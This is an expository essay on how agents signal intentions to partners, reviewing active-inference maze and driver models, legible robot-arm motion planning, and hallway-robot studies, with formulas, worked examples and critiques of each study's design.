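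Receivers can also use a signal without recognising that anyone meant to send it. Adults exaggerate their movements for young children. *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning* (Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues, 2026) considers how such signals help infants who cannot yet speak. An infant may follow a clearer movement more easily without understanding why the adult made it. Similarly, to use people's signals, the computer in the Tower Game needed only a model of how their moves relate to the tower they are building.

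## A model of a leader and a follower in a maze

In the signalling theory of Pezzulo and colleagues, the performer uses a calculation made solely to decide how much to exaggerate a movement. Maisto and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later tried to do without such a calculation. They simulated pairs of agents based on a general theory of perception and action, in which the agents score their plans without a term for signalling. An agent that knew the goal of a joint task still made an extra effort to show it to its partner. Maisto and colleagues call the earlier formulation ad hoc and argue that signalling emerges naturally in their model.

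### Two routes to a button

The maze is a five-by-five grid with walls in four cells, leaving a path round the edge and two corridors that cross in the middle. A red button and a blue button lie on opposite sides of the centre, each one cell away from it. The agents start at opposite ends of the corridor that runs between the buttons. At each step they can move one cell or wait, and they win if both end up on the same button.

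An agent can take a short or a long route to a button. On the short route, it takes two steps along the corridor to the centre and a third sideways onto the button. The first two steps are the same for either colour, so the partner can't tell which button the agent is heading for until the third. On the long route, the agent turns off at the first step, follows the edge and reaches the button from the far side, which takes five steps instead of three. The partner can infer the colour sooner on this route, because an agent heading efficiently for blue would not go round by the red side. Maisto and colleagues call plans that use the short route "pragmatic policies" and plans that use the long one "social epistemic policies".

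### What the agents minimise

*Active inference* is a theory in which agents perceive and act so as to minimise one quantity, free energy. Each agent has a model of how likely the hidden states of the world are, how actions change them and what it would observe in each. If Q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state s, its free energy after an observation o is

F = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − ln P(o)

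KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is zero when the agent's belief is the one Bayes' rule gives. The second term measures how surprising the observation was and does not depend on the belief. Adjusting the belief to minimise F therefore approximates Bayes' rule.

An agent choosing a plan has not yet made the observations that the plan will bring. It scores each plan π by its *expected free energy*, G, and favours plans with low scores. (*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) warns that G is not strictly the free energy the agent will register later, although researchers often describe it that way.) The theory also expresses preferences as probabilities. In the formula for G, P(o) describes the observations the agent wants, so an agent that wants to win gives winning a high probability:

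G(π) = KL(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)) + E[H(P(o | s))]

The first term, *risk*, is how far the outcomes the agent predicts diverge from those it prefers. The second, *ambiguity*, is how uncertain the agent would still be, on average, about what it will observe if it knew the hidden state. Fog, for example, increases ambiguity. For a plan with several steps, the agent adds up both terms over the steps.

In their preprint, Maisto and colleagues put a minus sign in front of both terms. Their choice rule makes a plan less likely as G rises, so an agent using that formula would seek out ambiguous and unwanted outcomes. The 2023 journal version has both terms positive, as above. It also relabels a graph of plan scores as negative expected free energy, which suggests that the mistake was in the printed formula, not the simulations.

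Neither term looks like a reward for information, but there is one inside them. Written out, the risk is

KL(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)) = −E[ln P(o)] − H(Q(o | π))

Adding the ambiguity and grouping the two entropies gives

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − { H(Q(o | π)) − E[H(P(o | s))] }

The part in braces is the agent's uncertainty about what it will observe, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the hidden state. This difference measures how much the observation and the state reveal about each other. It is the same in both directions, so it also equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's belief about the state, which is the information gain. In words:

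expected free energy = −(expected log-preference) − (information gain)

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) derives the same equality, which holds as long as the agent uses the same model to predict observations and to learn from them.

Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states and an agent can look at one of three lights. The first shows the right colour for the state 90% of the time, the second flashes green or amber at random, and the third is stuck on green. The agent doesn't care which colour it sees, so P(o) is 50% for each. In bits, the scores are:

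| Light | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Minus expected log-preference | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stuck on green | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Risk plus ambiguity equals the fifth column minus the sixth. The agent favours the only light that gives it any information, but it would favour another if reaching that light lowered the expected log-preference by more than 0.53 bits. Sadigh and colleagues needed a separate weight, λ, to compare information with driving reward, whereas here the strength of the agent's preferences sets the relative weight.

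### Two agents with no leader

Each agent in the maze holds beliefs about four possible joint goals: both press red, both press blue, or one of the two mismatches. In the first simulation, neither agent knows more than the other, and both start with 50% on red-red and 50% on blue-blue. They update these beliefs as they see where their partner goes, and again when they win or lose. They carry the updated beliefs into the next trial, but neither matching goal can start a trial above 70%, so that the agents can still change their minds.

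Over 100 runs, the success rate rose from 50% to above 90% within a few trials. The two agents' beliefs diverged little at first because both agents were equally unsure. The divergence grew as they leaned towards different colours and shrank as they settled on one. Maisto and colleagues left outlying values out of this curve, so the agents may have agreed less closely than it suggests. In a longer run, the researchers sometimes switched one agent's belief to the other colour, and the pair usually recovered within one or a few trials. An agent with a weak belief tended to follow its partner, while two agents with strong and opposite beliefs each acted on their own belief and lost.

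Maisto and colleagues tested whether the agents could have learned all this from winning and losing alone. They removed the agents' ability to infer a goal from the partner's position and kept the feedback. Success fell sharply, and the pairs kept switching between red and blue without their beliefs converging. With feedback weighted as it was, the agents needed to infer goals from each other's positions, though Maisto and colleagues grant that giving feedback more weight could also have improved the results.

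### When only the leader knows

In the second simulation, the leader knows which button both agents must press, for example the red one. The follower knows only that they must press the same button. On average over 100 runs, the leader was very likely to take the long route during the first five trials. This preference then weakened, and from about trial 10 the leader was more likely to take the short route. The follower took the short route in almost every trial. In the one run that Maisto and colleagues show in detail, the pair failed in the first two of 30 trials and succeeded in the rest.

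They then repeated the simulation without the ambiguity term of expected free energy, which they call its epistemic component. Leaders took the long route significantly less often, and the pair's beliefs and success rate improved more slowly.

This supports their account, but removing ambiguity doesn't remove the whole reward for information. As *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains, information gain is the difference between two entropies, one in the risk term and the other in the ambiguity term. Without the ambiguity column, the three lights would score 0, 0 and 1. The agent could no longer tell the reliable light from the random one, but it would still avoid the stuck light, because the risk term favours observations the agent can't predict. Some of the long routes that remained in the control may have come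 from the entropy in the risk term. Scoring plans by expected log-preference alone would show what a leader does when information isn't rewarded.

### What a leader can be unsure about

It is odd that a leader who knows the answer benefits from an epistemic term. As Maisto and colleagues point out in the preprint, epistemic behaviour in most active inference models reduces an agent's own uncertainty, not someone else's. They say their leader signals because expected free energy balances preferences and information automatically, and because the leader's model represents the goal as shared by the two agents.

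The second reason is the important one. A leader who knows that the goal is red starts by assigning 50% probability to red-red and 50% to red-blue, where the first colour is its own and the second is the follower's. It is certain of its own colour, but its belief has an entropy of 1 bit because the follower might press either button. Maisto and colleagues treat this entropy as the leader's estimate of the follower's uncertainty. A plan scores higher if it is expected to reduce this entropy, just as looking at the reliable light did.

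The substitution works when the follower is undecided, but the leader can also be confident about what the follower will do when the follower doesn't know the correct action. Suppose the leader becomes 95% sure that the follower will wrongly press blue. The entropy of the shared goal drops to 0.29 bits, so the epistemic term gives the leader less reason to signal to a mistaken follower than to an undecided one. The 2013 theory avoids this problem because its penalty depends on how likely the partner is to recognise the *correct* action.

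The leader's model also leaves out the effect of a signal. It predicts how moves change the agents' positions, but does not allow a move to change the joint goal within a trial. The leader therefore treats the follower's colour as already fixed and the long route as a way to find out what it is. Pezzulo and Nolfi's simulated agent similarly made a detour to read a coloured cue. The leader's long route helps the follower because the follower watches the same positions and updates its own belief from them.

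### How much the map does

The agents do not work out from scratch what a position reveals. Maisto and colleagues give them a formula, in which a position counts as evidence for red according to how much closer it is to the red button than to the blue one:

evidence for red = (distance to blue) / (distance to red + distance to blue)

Distances are measured in a straight line, ignoring the walls. The evidence for red then grows along the two routes to the red button as follows.

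| Steps taken | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.00 (on the button) | 0.69 |
| 4 | | 0.75 |
| 5 | | 1.00 (on the button) |

The formula depends only on how close the agent is to each button, so the agents do not reason about detours as a person might. Maisto and colleagues explain that going round by the red side is rational only if the goal is red. Someone who reasoned that way would be almost sure of the goal after the first step, but the formula gives a probability of 0.59. The researchers acknowledge that a more complex measure could include the direction of movement, but they found distance sufficient for this maze.

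The long route helps because the follower reaches the centre after two steps and must then choose. But the maze allows waiting, so the follower could stay there for one step, see the leader turn onto a button and join it. That would take four steps, one fewer than the leader's detour. The simulation therefore shows that this leader prefers signalling, not that signalling is the most efficient way to coordinate.

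The formula may also explain why the follower hardly ever takes the long route. The entropy of the shared goal can't explain this, because the follower's belief starts with the same entropy as the leader's, 1 bit. Maisto and colleagues say that the follower doesn't benefit from taking the long route. The likely reason is that the model multiplies the evidence from the two agents' positions to get the likelihood of each joint goal. Four steps along the red side, the leader's own position contributes 0.75 to both joint goals it considers possible, red-red and red-blue. In the same place, the follower's position would contribute 0.75 to red-red but only 0.25 to blue-blue, an average of 0.5, which is no better than staying in the corridor. So the signalling seems to depend on the combination of this map and the belief the researchers gave the leader.

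Another part of the model more directly favours positions that reveal the goal. An agent sees its partner's position with only 75% reliability when the two agents' positions reveal little about the goal, and with up to 100% reliability when they reveal a lot. This part of the ambiguity would be equal for all plans if visibility were the same everywhere, but because visibility varies, a plan that leads both agents to positions that reveal more about the goal gets a better score.

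The researchers also built some of the fading into the model. They multiply the evidence from each position by a factor that shrinks as the agent becomes more certain of the goal, which they describe as a simple form of attention. The factor is 1 when the most likely goal has a 50% chance and 0.8 when it has a 70% chance, the highest probability the model allows at the start of a trial. Maisto and colleagues attribute the leader's switch to the short route to falling uncertainty, which lowers the epistemic value of the long one. That must be part of the reason, but a belief of 70% to 30% still has an entropy of 0.88 bits, only about an eighth less than at even odds. Such a small drop could change the leader's choice if the two routes already had similar scores, and the shrinking evidence also favours the short route. Running the simulation with the factor held at 1 would separate the two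 effects.

The model has no term for signalling, but the researchers supplied most of what makes the leader signal. The result is still useful because it shows that an agent can inform a partner with the same calculation it uses to inform itself. It is uncertain how far this extends to other tasks, since each would need its own shared goal and its own map of what behaviour reveals. The leader signals less as its partner becomes surer, as people did in Pezzulo and Dindo's Tower Game. But because the long route always takes two extra steps, the simulation can't show whether the leader would signal less if signalling cost more, as the players in Leibfried and colleagues' experiment did.

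Larger groups would be harder to model. Two agents and 21 positions give 1,764 hidden states, and a third agent who could also choose red or blue would bring the number to 74,088. Maisto and colleagues suggest that each agent could instead keep one belief about an average member of the group, but they have not tried this.

### Partners with minds and interests of their own

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) make two of these criticisms in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*: that the maze agents must have identical goals, and that the model is "carefully tailored" so that the partner's location carries information about the goal. Their own agent keeps separate beliefs about the world and about what its partner believes, and plans by simulating the partner's choice before making its own.

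In the first test, two agents had to swap corners on a three-by-three grid. Two ordinary agents both headed through the centre, collided and got stuck permanently. When one agent could model the other, it expected its partner to take the centre and went round. In a second task, both agents knew where one apple was, and the agent with the partner model left it to the other and found an apple elsewhere. The ordinary agents were a weak baseline in the first task because they treated every possible move by their partner as equally likely. Neither task required signalling, since the agent with the partner model only had to predict its partner and keep out of the way. Keeping separate beliefs for each agent would let a leader represent a follower who is confident but wrong, but the leader would still need a reason to care about the follower's error.

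In the maze the leader has that reason, because it can't win unless the follower does. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without it. Its active inference agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. An agent can learn to predict its partner, and can also give some weight, w, to the partner's score and 1 − w to its own. In a single round against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 whatever the weight and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − w), so cooperating is better only if w is above 0.4.

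In the simulations, agents that predicted their partners but gave no weight to their partners' scores mostly defected. Pairs cooperated steadily when both agents gave enough weight to each other's scores, but an agent that cared much more than its partner did could be systematically exploited. Understanding a partner is therefore not enough to make an agent helpful. This could not have been found in the maze, where a single win counts for both agents.

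Maisto and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet cover competitive settings, or mixed ones where interests partly conflict, and call extending it to these settings a key challenge. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, apply active inference to such games, with two or three players who each keep a separate belief about every other player. They find that the group's expected free energy is not necessarily minimised. But their players always see one another's moves perfectly and assume that everyone makes the move they intend, so nobody could gain by making a move easier to read.

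A competitor may also want to be misread. Pezzulo and colleagues noted in 2013 that footballers feint by exaggerating a movement they don't intend to complete. Expected free energy favours actions that reduce uncertainty, but not actions that create it in someone else. To want to mislead its follower, a leader would need a preference about what the follower believes, which would be the kind of special mechanism the maze model was designed to avoid.

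## A robot arm that shows which object it will take

People who had to grasp a bottle together raised a hand higher than necessary to show a partner which end they were heading for. A robot arm can also exaggerate its movement to show where it is going. Suppose it is reaching for one of two objects close together on a table, a red one on the left and a green one on the right, and a person nearby will take the other. If the arm goes straight to the green object, the person can't tell for much of the way which one it will take. Swinging out to the right first makes it clear sooner that the arm is going to the green one.

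Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that predictability and legibility can conflict. *Predictable* motion matches what observers would expect if they already knew the goal. *Legible* motion lets observers who don't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Similarly, a diary in someone's usual scrawl looks as their friends would expect, but it may be hard to read.

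With only one object on the table, the straight path is both predictable and legible. The two properties conflict when the straight path would also suit another goal.

### Scoring a path

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the full method. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and they represent this with a cost, C, for every path. The most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost. Observers regard other paths as possible, but exponentially less likely as their cost rises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an observer will assign to a goal G after watching the hand move from its start S to its current position Q:

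P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

V_G(S) is the lowest cost of reaching G from the start, and V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of reaching it from the hand's current position. G is therefore likely to be the goal if the cost of the path so far plus V_G(Q) is only slightly more than V_G(S).

The legibility of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal, G*, along it:

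legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger for early moments because the goal becomes obvious anyway as the hand arrives. The planner starts with the most predictable path and adjusts it in small steps to raise this score. It swings the arm away from the other object because that raises the probability of the true goal, not because anyone programmed it to exaggerate.

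Suppose, with invented numbers, that the objects are 20 cm apart and the hand starts 40 cm in front of the point midway between them. Each centimetre of path costs 0.3, and the observer initially thinks both goals equally likely. The cost of the path so far is the same for both goals, so it cancels out, leaving

P(green) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (distance to red − distance to green)))

The table compares a straight path to the green object with one that swings out to 14 cm right of the start and one that swings out to 40 cm. It gives the probability of green after the hand has moved forward 10, 20 and 30 cm, and weights these probabilities 3, 2 and 1. The last column subtracts a penalty of 0.005 for each centimetre of path.

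| Path | Length | Green at 10 cm | Green at 20 cm | Green at 30 cm | Legibility | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41 cm | 62% | 79% | 95% | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Gentle curve | 45 cm | 86% | 96% | 99% | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Wide curve | 82 cm | 98% | over 99% | over 99% | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The gentle curve adds 4 cm to the path and 0.19 to its legibility. The wide curve adds another 37 cm but only 0.07 more legibility. With the penalty, the gentle curve is best, but without it the planner would choose the wide one.

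### When the arm exaggerates too much

With the cost function from Dragan and Srinivasa's example, which is based on squared speed, the score keeps rising however far the path swings out. This is a flaw in the model of the observer, which only compares the goals on its list. The penalty for a detour counts equally against all of them and cancels out. A real person who sees an arm swing far to one side may decide that it is broken or going for neither object.

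In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore set an upper limit, β (beta), on the cost of a path. They call the paths within this limit a "trust region" because they trust their model of the observer only there. When a path reaches the limit, the planner in effect maximises legibility − λC, with λ set to keep the cost at β. The last column of the table is based on the same maximisation, but with a fixed λ.

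Even moderate exaggeration doesn't always help. If three objects stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the straight path is the most legible, because a curve to either side would suggest the object on that side. Exaggeration can also be less attractive when there is an obstacle. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path passes closer to the obstacle than people would expect, because that side is away from the other goal.

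### What people understood from the videos

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each reaching for one of two objects. Some participants imagined the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. On average, they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale. But this did not hold for HERB, whose legible path seemed at least as natural. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each described a different path. One thought its big hand would come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. This is a serious difficulty for the method, because the planner needs a model of what each observer considers efficient.

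Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier they gave it. Participants averaged 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between the two kinds of path was statistically significant but small.

A second experiment tested the limit on exaggeration with seven versions of the dot's path and 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until β reached 40, then levelled off. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall, and suspected that it didn't because most viewers of the widest curves answered before the strange middle part. They therefore showed 90 people the whole first half of a path before asking. Confidence was higher at β = 40 than on the straight path or at β = 320, and at 320 more people believed that the dot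 was going for neither object. (The paper treats two results as significant despite printing p-values of 0.28 and 0.45, which look like misprints for 0.028 and 0.045.)

### Does guessing sooner save time?

In Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, 18 people prepared tea orders with a real robot, which is harder than watching a video of one. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups stood close together, participants identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but when the cups were further apart, the type of motion made no difference.

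Legible motion had a less clear effect on the time to complete the order. Fifteen of the 18 participants finished sooner with it, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). In video recordings, some participants identified the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. They might have saved more time with practice, but the study was too short to show this.

The robot also used a third kind of motion, which only had to avoid collisions and reach the cup. It did far worse than the other two, but the researchers had deliberately chosen the least legible of several such paths. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct one. In an online follow-up, 16 people who did not have to work out the goal mostly chose the direct path as the one they expected, so people seem to regard a movement as natural if it has helped them.

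### Robots that learn to be legible

Recent planners learn legible movement from examples instead of optimising each path from scratch. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path step by step. A user can set the path's legibility from −1 (highly ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (highly legible). At the most legible setting, a simulated arm always reached the right block. Its paths scored about as well as those of an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, and better than those of a model trained without regard to legibility.

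However, these scores come from formulas, not from people watching the arm. The formula used for training includes only the hand's position, not its speed or direction of movement, though a person would probably notice both. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) also points out that Legibility Diffuser doesn't account for how ambiguous the scene is and needs someone to set the amount of exaggeration manually. Such a robot could make a pointless detour when only one object is within reach.

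The ambiguous setting is useful against an opponent. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes that a planner that predicts what an observer will infer can use those predictions to mislead as well as to inform.

A robot arm that helps someone steer it pursues the user's goal rather than one of its own. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the arm moves to show which goal it has inferred for the user, and shows how confident it is by how much control it takes. This could let the user correct a wrong guess early.

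### Where the observer is standing

A curve to the right is obvious to someone facing the robot but hard to see for someone looking along the line through the two objects. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes how Nikolaidis and colleagues deal with this by projecting the path and the goals onto the observer's plane of view before calculating legibility. *Legibot* (2024) drops the assumption that the observer sees the whole movement, and adds a cost term that encourages a service robot to stay within the person's field of view.

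If several people are watching from different places, one path may not make the goal clear to all of them. *Through the Clutter* (2024) reports that Faria and colleagues optimise the path for the whole group instead of for one person. The resulting path is a compromise, so someone with an awkward view may still be unable to tell the goal early.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

People who share a hallway with a robot are moving too, and they may not care about its final destination. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a 2-metre-wide hallway while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. One moved to show its destination, three moved to show which side they would pass on, and one only avoided collisions.

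The researchers counted a passing distance as comfortable if the centres of the two were at least 0.8 metres apart. They measured how long before the closest approach the two were on course to pass at such a distance.

| What the robot signalled | Time before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Rated competence (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
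| Passing side, chosen to avoid the person's predicted side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination did no good because the robot was obviously going to the far end, and knowing this didn't help anyone decide which way to step. People also sped up and slowed down more abruptly around this robot than around the three that signalled a side.

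Goyal and colleagues take a course that becomes comfortable earlier as a sign that people understood sooner which way the robot would pass. But a robot that moves aside early makes the course more comfortable whether or not anyone has understood it. People's answers about whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between versions. The robot that chose sides at random is the most informative comparison, because it signalled without adapting to the person. People passed it more smoothly than the robot that signalled nothing, but they did not rate it as more competent. They seem to have liked a robot that gave way to them at least as much as one that was easy to understand.

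In a second study, another 45 people walked the hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two adaptive versions still settled the passing side 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that signalled nothing. Ratings no longer differed significantly. Participants in both studies had to wait for a gong before each crossing, so the results can't show whether legible motion would get people to their destination faster.

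### When the observer sees something else

A robot that curves away from an object assumes that the observer knows the object is there. In *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry*, Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the observer does not. In their simulated room, an agent goes to fetch either an apple or a pear. It can see both, but the observer has a fixed view that may include both, one or neither.

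Suppose the agent is fetching the apple. If the observer can see both fruits, curving away from the pear helps, as it did with the robot arm. If the observer can see only the pear, the curve still helps, because it shows that the agent isn't going for the pear. But if the observer can see only the apple, the direct path is clearer, and a curve makes the agent seem to be ignoring the apple. If the observer can see neither, a detour wastes time without giving them any information.

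Fukuchi and colleagues' planner tracks what the agent believes about the room, what the observer probably believes, and what the observer probably thinks the agent believes. It takes a more revealing step only if that step raises the probability the observer assigns to the true goal by enough to justify the extra cost. The researchers compared it with a planner that assumes the observer sees whatever the agent sees, and with an agent that ignores the observer.

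The researchers first used neural networks as observers, in 695 arrangements of the fruit. On average, the networks inferred the goal better when the planner allowed for the observer's view. The improvement over the planner that assumed a shared view was small, and appeared only when the agent knew something the observer did not. The researchers had left out arrangements in which all three agents moved identically, so the average benefit across all arrangements would be smaller.

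Twelve students then watched the agents and pressed a key when they thought they knew which fruit the agent would fetch. When only the pear was visible and the agent took its ordinary path to the apple, all of them answered wrongly within two seconds. Both legible planners reduced these mistakes. When only the apple was visible, the needless curve delayed people's answers. Fukuchi and colleagues had expected it to cause wrong answers too, but it did not, perhaps because the odd movement made people wait. The students rated both legible planners as clearer than the ordinary agent, with no significant difference between the two, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest difference.

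This planner needs to know what the observer can see, which is harder to work out when people walk around. A robot might get some clues from how they move. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, found that the moves of 102 people in an online game gave noisy evidence of how they expected another agent to behave.

### When a light, a look or a word works better

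*Communicative Robot Signals* (Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) classifies signals by their origin, whether they are deliberate, what they refer to, whether they are genuine, and how explicit they are. A curved reach is deliberate and refers to an object, but the observer has to interpret it. Robots also send unintended signals. When one robot moved about to reset its navigation system, people thought it was confused or being extra careful.

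Neither Dragan and Srinivasa nor Fukuchi and colleagues compared altered motion with a light, a gaze cue or speech. But their results suggest that motion falls short for the middle object in a row of three, where no curve is clearer than the straight path. A light beside the object would identify it at once, or the robot could name its colour. Speech should work better than a light when the observer can't see the objects, since "I'm getting the apple" doesn't depend on knowing where the apple is. It also reaches someone who is looking the other way.

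A gaze cue can come before the arm moves. Dragan and Srinivasa cropped the person's head out of their videos so that gaze would not affect the results. Turning towards something can also direct people to it. Holthaus and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot used visual signals modelled on those of trained hearing dogs to lead people to the source of a sound. But a gaze cue works only if the observer can see the robot's head, and it may be as ambiguous as a straight reach if two objects are very close together.

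These alternatives also have drawbacks. People have to learn what a light means, as they do with displays on driverless cars, and speech takes time and may interrupt a conversation. A slightly curved reach is probably enough when there are only two objects and one attentive person can see both clearly.

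## Two drivers at an intersection

A robot arm can show where it is going with a curved path, a light or a spoken word. Two drivers approaching the same crossing can similarly brake, wave or flash their headlights, but they also have traffic rules, so each knows what the other should do before either acts. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) simulated two such drivers in *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* to see what movement, rules and signals each contribute.

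The six researchers work at Delft University of Technology and at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. Three were Waymo employees, and Waymo also paid Delft for part of the research. Two patent applications may cover some of the techniques. Waymo has a commercial interest in the subject because developers can test driverless cars in simulation against model drivers like these.

### What each driver expects

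Two one-lane roads cross at right angles. Car A starts 65 metres from the crossing, car B starts between 65 and 90 metres away, and both travel at 10 metres per second. The drivers hardly steer, so they have to settle who goes first by changing speed.

Each driver uses active inference and scores its plans by their expected free energy, as the agents in the maze did. It predicts that the other car will continue roughly as it is, with some random variation, and keeps to its own plan until enough evidence builds up that the plan is going badly. This delay is meant to give the drivers humanlike reaction times. The delay comes from an earlier model of a single driver, which Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) compared with human data in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*.

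Rules act as a filter on the predictions. If a possible future has the other car breaking a rule, the driver multiplies that future's probability by 0.02, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose, with an invented figure, that B enters the crossing first in 30% of the futures A considers. If A has priority, the filter cuts this to

0.02 × 0.3 / (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 0.8%

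A is now almost certain that it can go first, without having seen B do anything. In every run, the drivers expect each other to stay in lane and keep to the speed limit. Some runs also have stop signs and a rule that whoever is closer to the crossing goes first. The drivers obey the rules themselves, because breaking one carries a very large penalty.

### When a driver asks

In other runs, a driver can also ask what the other intends or signal that it will yield. The model does not specify how, but Schumann and colleagues suggest that a driver could ask by seeking eye contact and signal yielding with a hand gesture.

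Each driver holds a probability p that the other intends to yield. It assumes that the other will answer clearly and honestly, so it expects an answer to remove all its uncertainty. The epistemic value of asking is therefore the whole entropy of the belief, here in nats, and the driver asks only if this exceeds the effort:

net value of asking = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) − effort

The effort of signalling is 0.125. At a stop sign, it is ten times as high until the driver has stopped, which keeps drivers from signalling too early.

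| Chance that the other will yield | Epistemic value of asking | Net value | Net value before stopping at a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.57 | −0.56 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.75 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.07 | −1.05 |
| 98% | 0.10 | −0.03 | −1.15 |

The epistemic value peaks when p is 50%, where the driver is least sure. Without a stop sign, asking is worthwhile when p is between about 3% and 97%. At a stop sign, asking is never worthwhile before the driver has stopped.

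The formula measures the driver's uncertainty but not whether the answer would change what the driver does. This matters because only signals can change the driver's belief about whether the other driver intends to yield; how close the two cars are does not affect it. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that a driver with a long lead may therefore ask as readily as one with no lead, although nobody would seriously expect the car behind to go first. They also chose the effort of 0.125 by tuning the model, much as Sadigh and colleagues chose λ for their probing car.

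A driver answers a question for a different reason, which is to avoid a penalty, though the answer also reduces the other driver's uncertainty. If a driver believes the other is asking and expects to arrive second, it can signal that it will yield and lose 0.125, or stay silent and lose 10,000. It also loses 10,000 if it signals without intending to yield. The model assumes honesty and helpfulness, so the simulation can't show why drivers would have either.

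Only asking has epistemic value in this model. A driver never slows down or edges forward to see how the other will respond, or to make its own plan easier to read. Its braking informs the other driver only because the other is watching. By contrast, the cars that tested whether drivers were paying attention chose movements to gain information, as do the drivers in Li and colleagues' lane-change model, which includes a reward for inquiry.

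### Who gets through

Schumann and colleagues ran four versions of the model 50 times from each of six starting distances.

| What the drivers can use | Deadlocks from equal distances | From other distances |
|---|---|---|
| Movement only | Nearly half | A always goes first if it leads by 5 metres or more |
| Movement and rules | 20% | Some deadlocks even when A has a long lead, and B sometimes goes first |
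| Movement and signals | None | No deadlocks |
| Movement, rules and signals | None | A few deadlocks |

With only 50 runs, these figures are approximate. A version that deadlocks in 20% of runs could have a true rate from about 11% to 33%, and one with no deadlocks could still have a true rate of up to 7%.

In one early resolution, the drivers can judge each other only by their movement, and A starts 5 metres ahead. Both foresee a collision. B worries that A might slow down, and A worries that B might speed up. A considers this unlikely because B would have to break the speed limit, so A is slower to give up its plan. After 3.8 seconds, B makes a new plan and brakes. At 4.4 seconds, A perceives the braking, predicts that its lead will grow, and crosses without slowing down. B braked to avoid a collision, but A also learned from the braking that it could go.

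The deadlock begins with both cars at the same distance from the intersection. The drivers again foresee a collision, but now they brake at about the same time and about equally hard, so neither gains a lead. By 8.6 seconds both have stopped. Each driver thinks the other might pull out at any moment, and neither is sure enough of a clear path to go. In other runs from the same start, one driver happens to brake slightly harder, and the other takes the small lead and crosses.

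Real drivers can end such a standoff by creeping forward to see what the other does, as Sadigh and colleagues' car did. The modelled drivers have no incentive to do this because movement has no epistemic value for them. The high deadlock rate may therefore result as much from what the model leaves out as from the limits of communicating by movement.

Rules help in two ways. A driver that believes it has priority will act on a smaller lead than it otherwise would. Stop signs also make both cars brake for longer, which gives random differences more time to put one car ahead. This second effect doesn't depend on knowing what the other driver intends, so the fall from nearly half to 20% overstates how much the rules achieve by reducing uncertainty.

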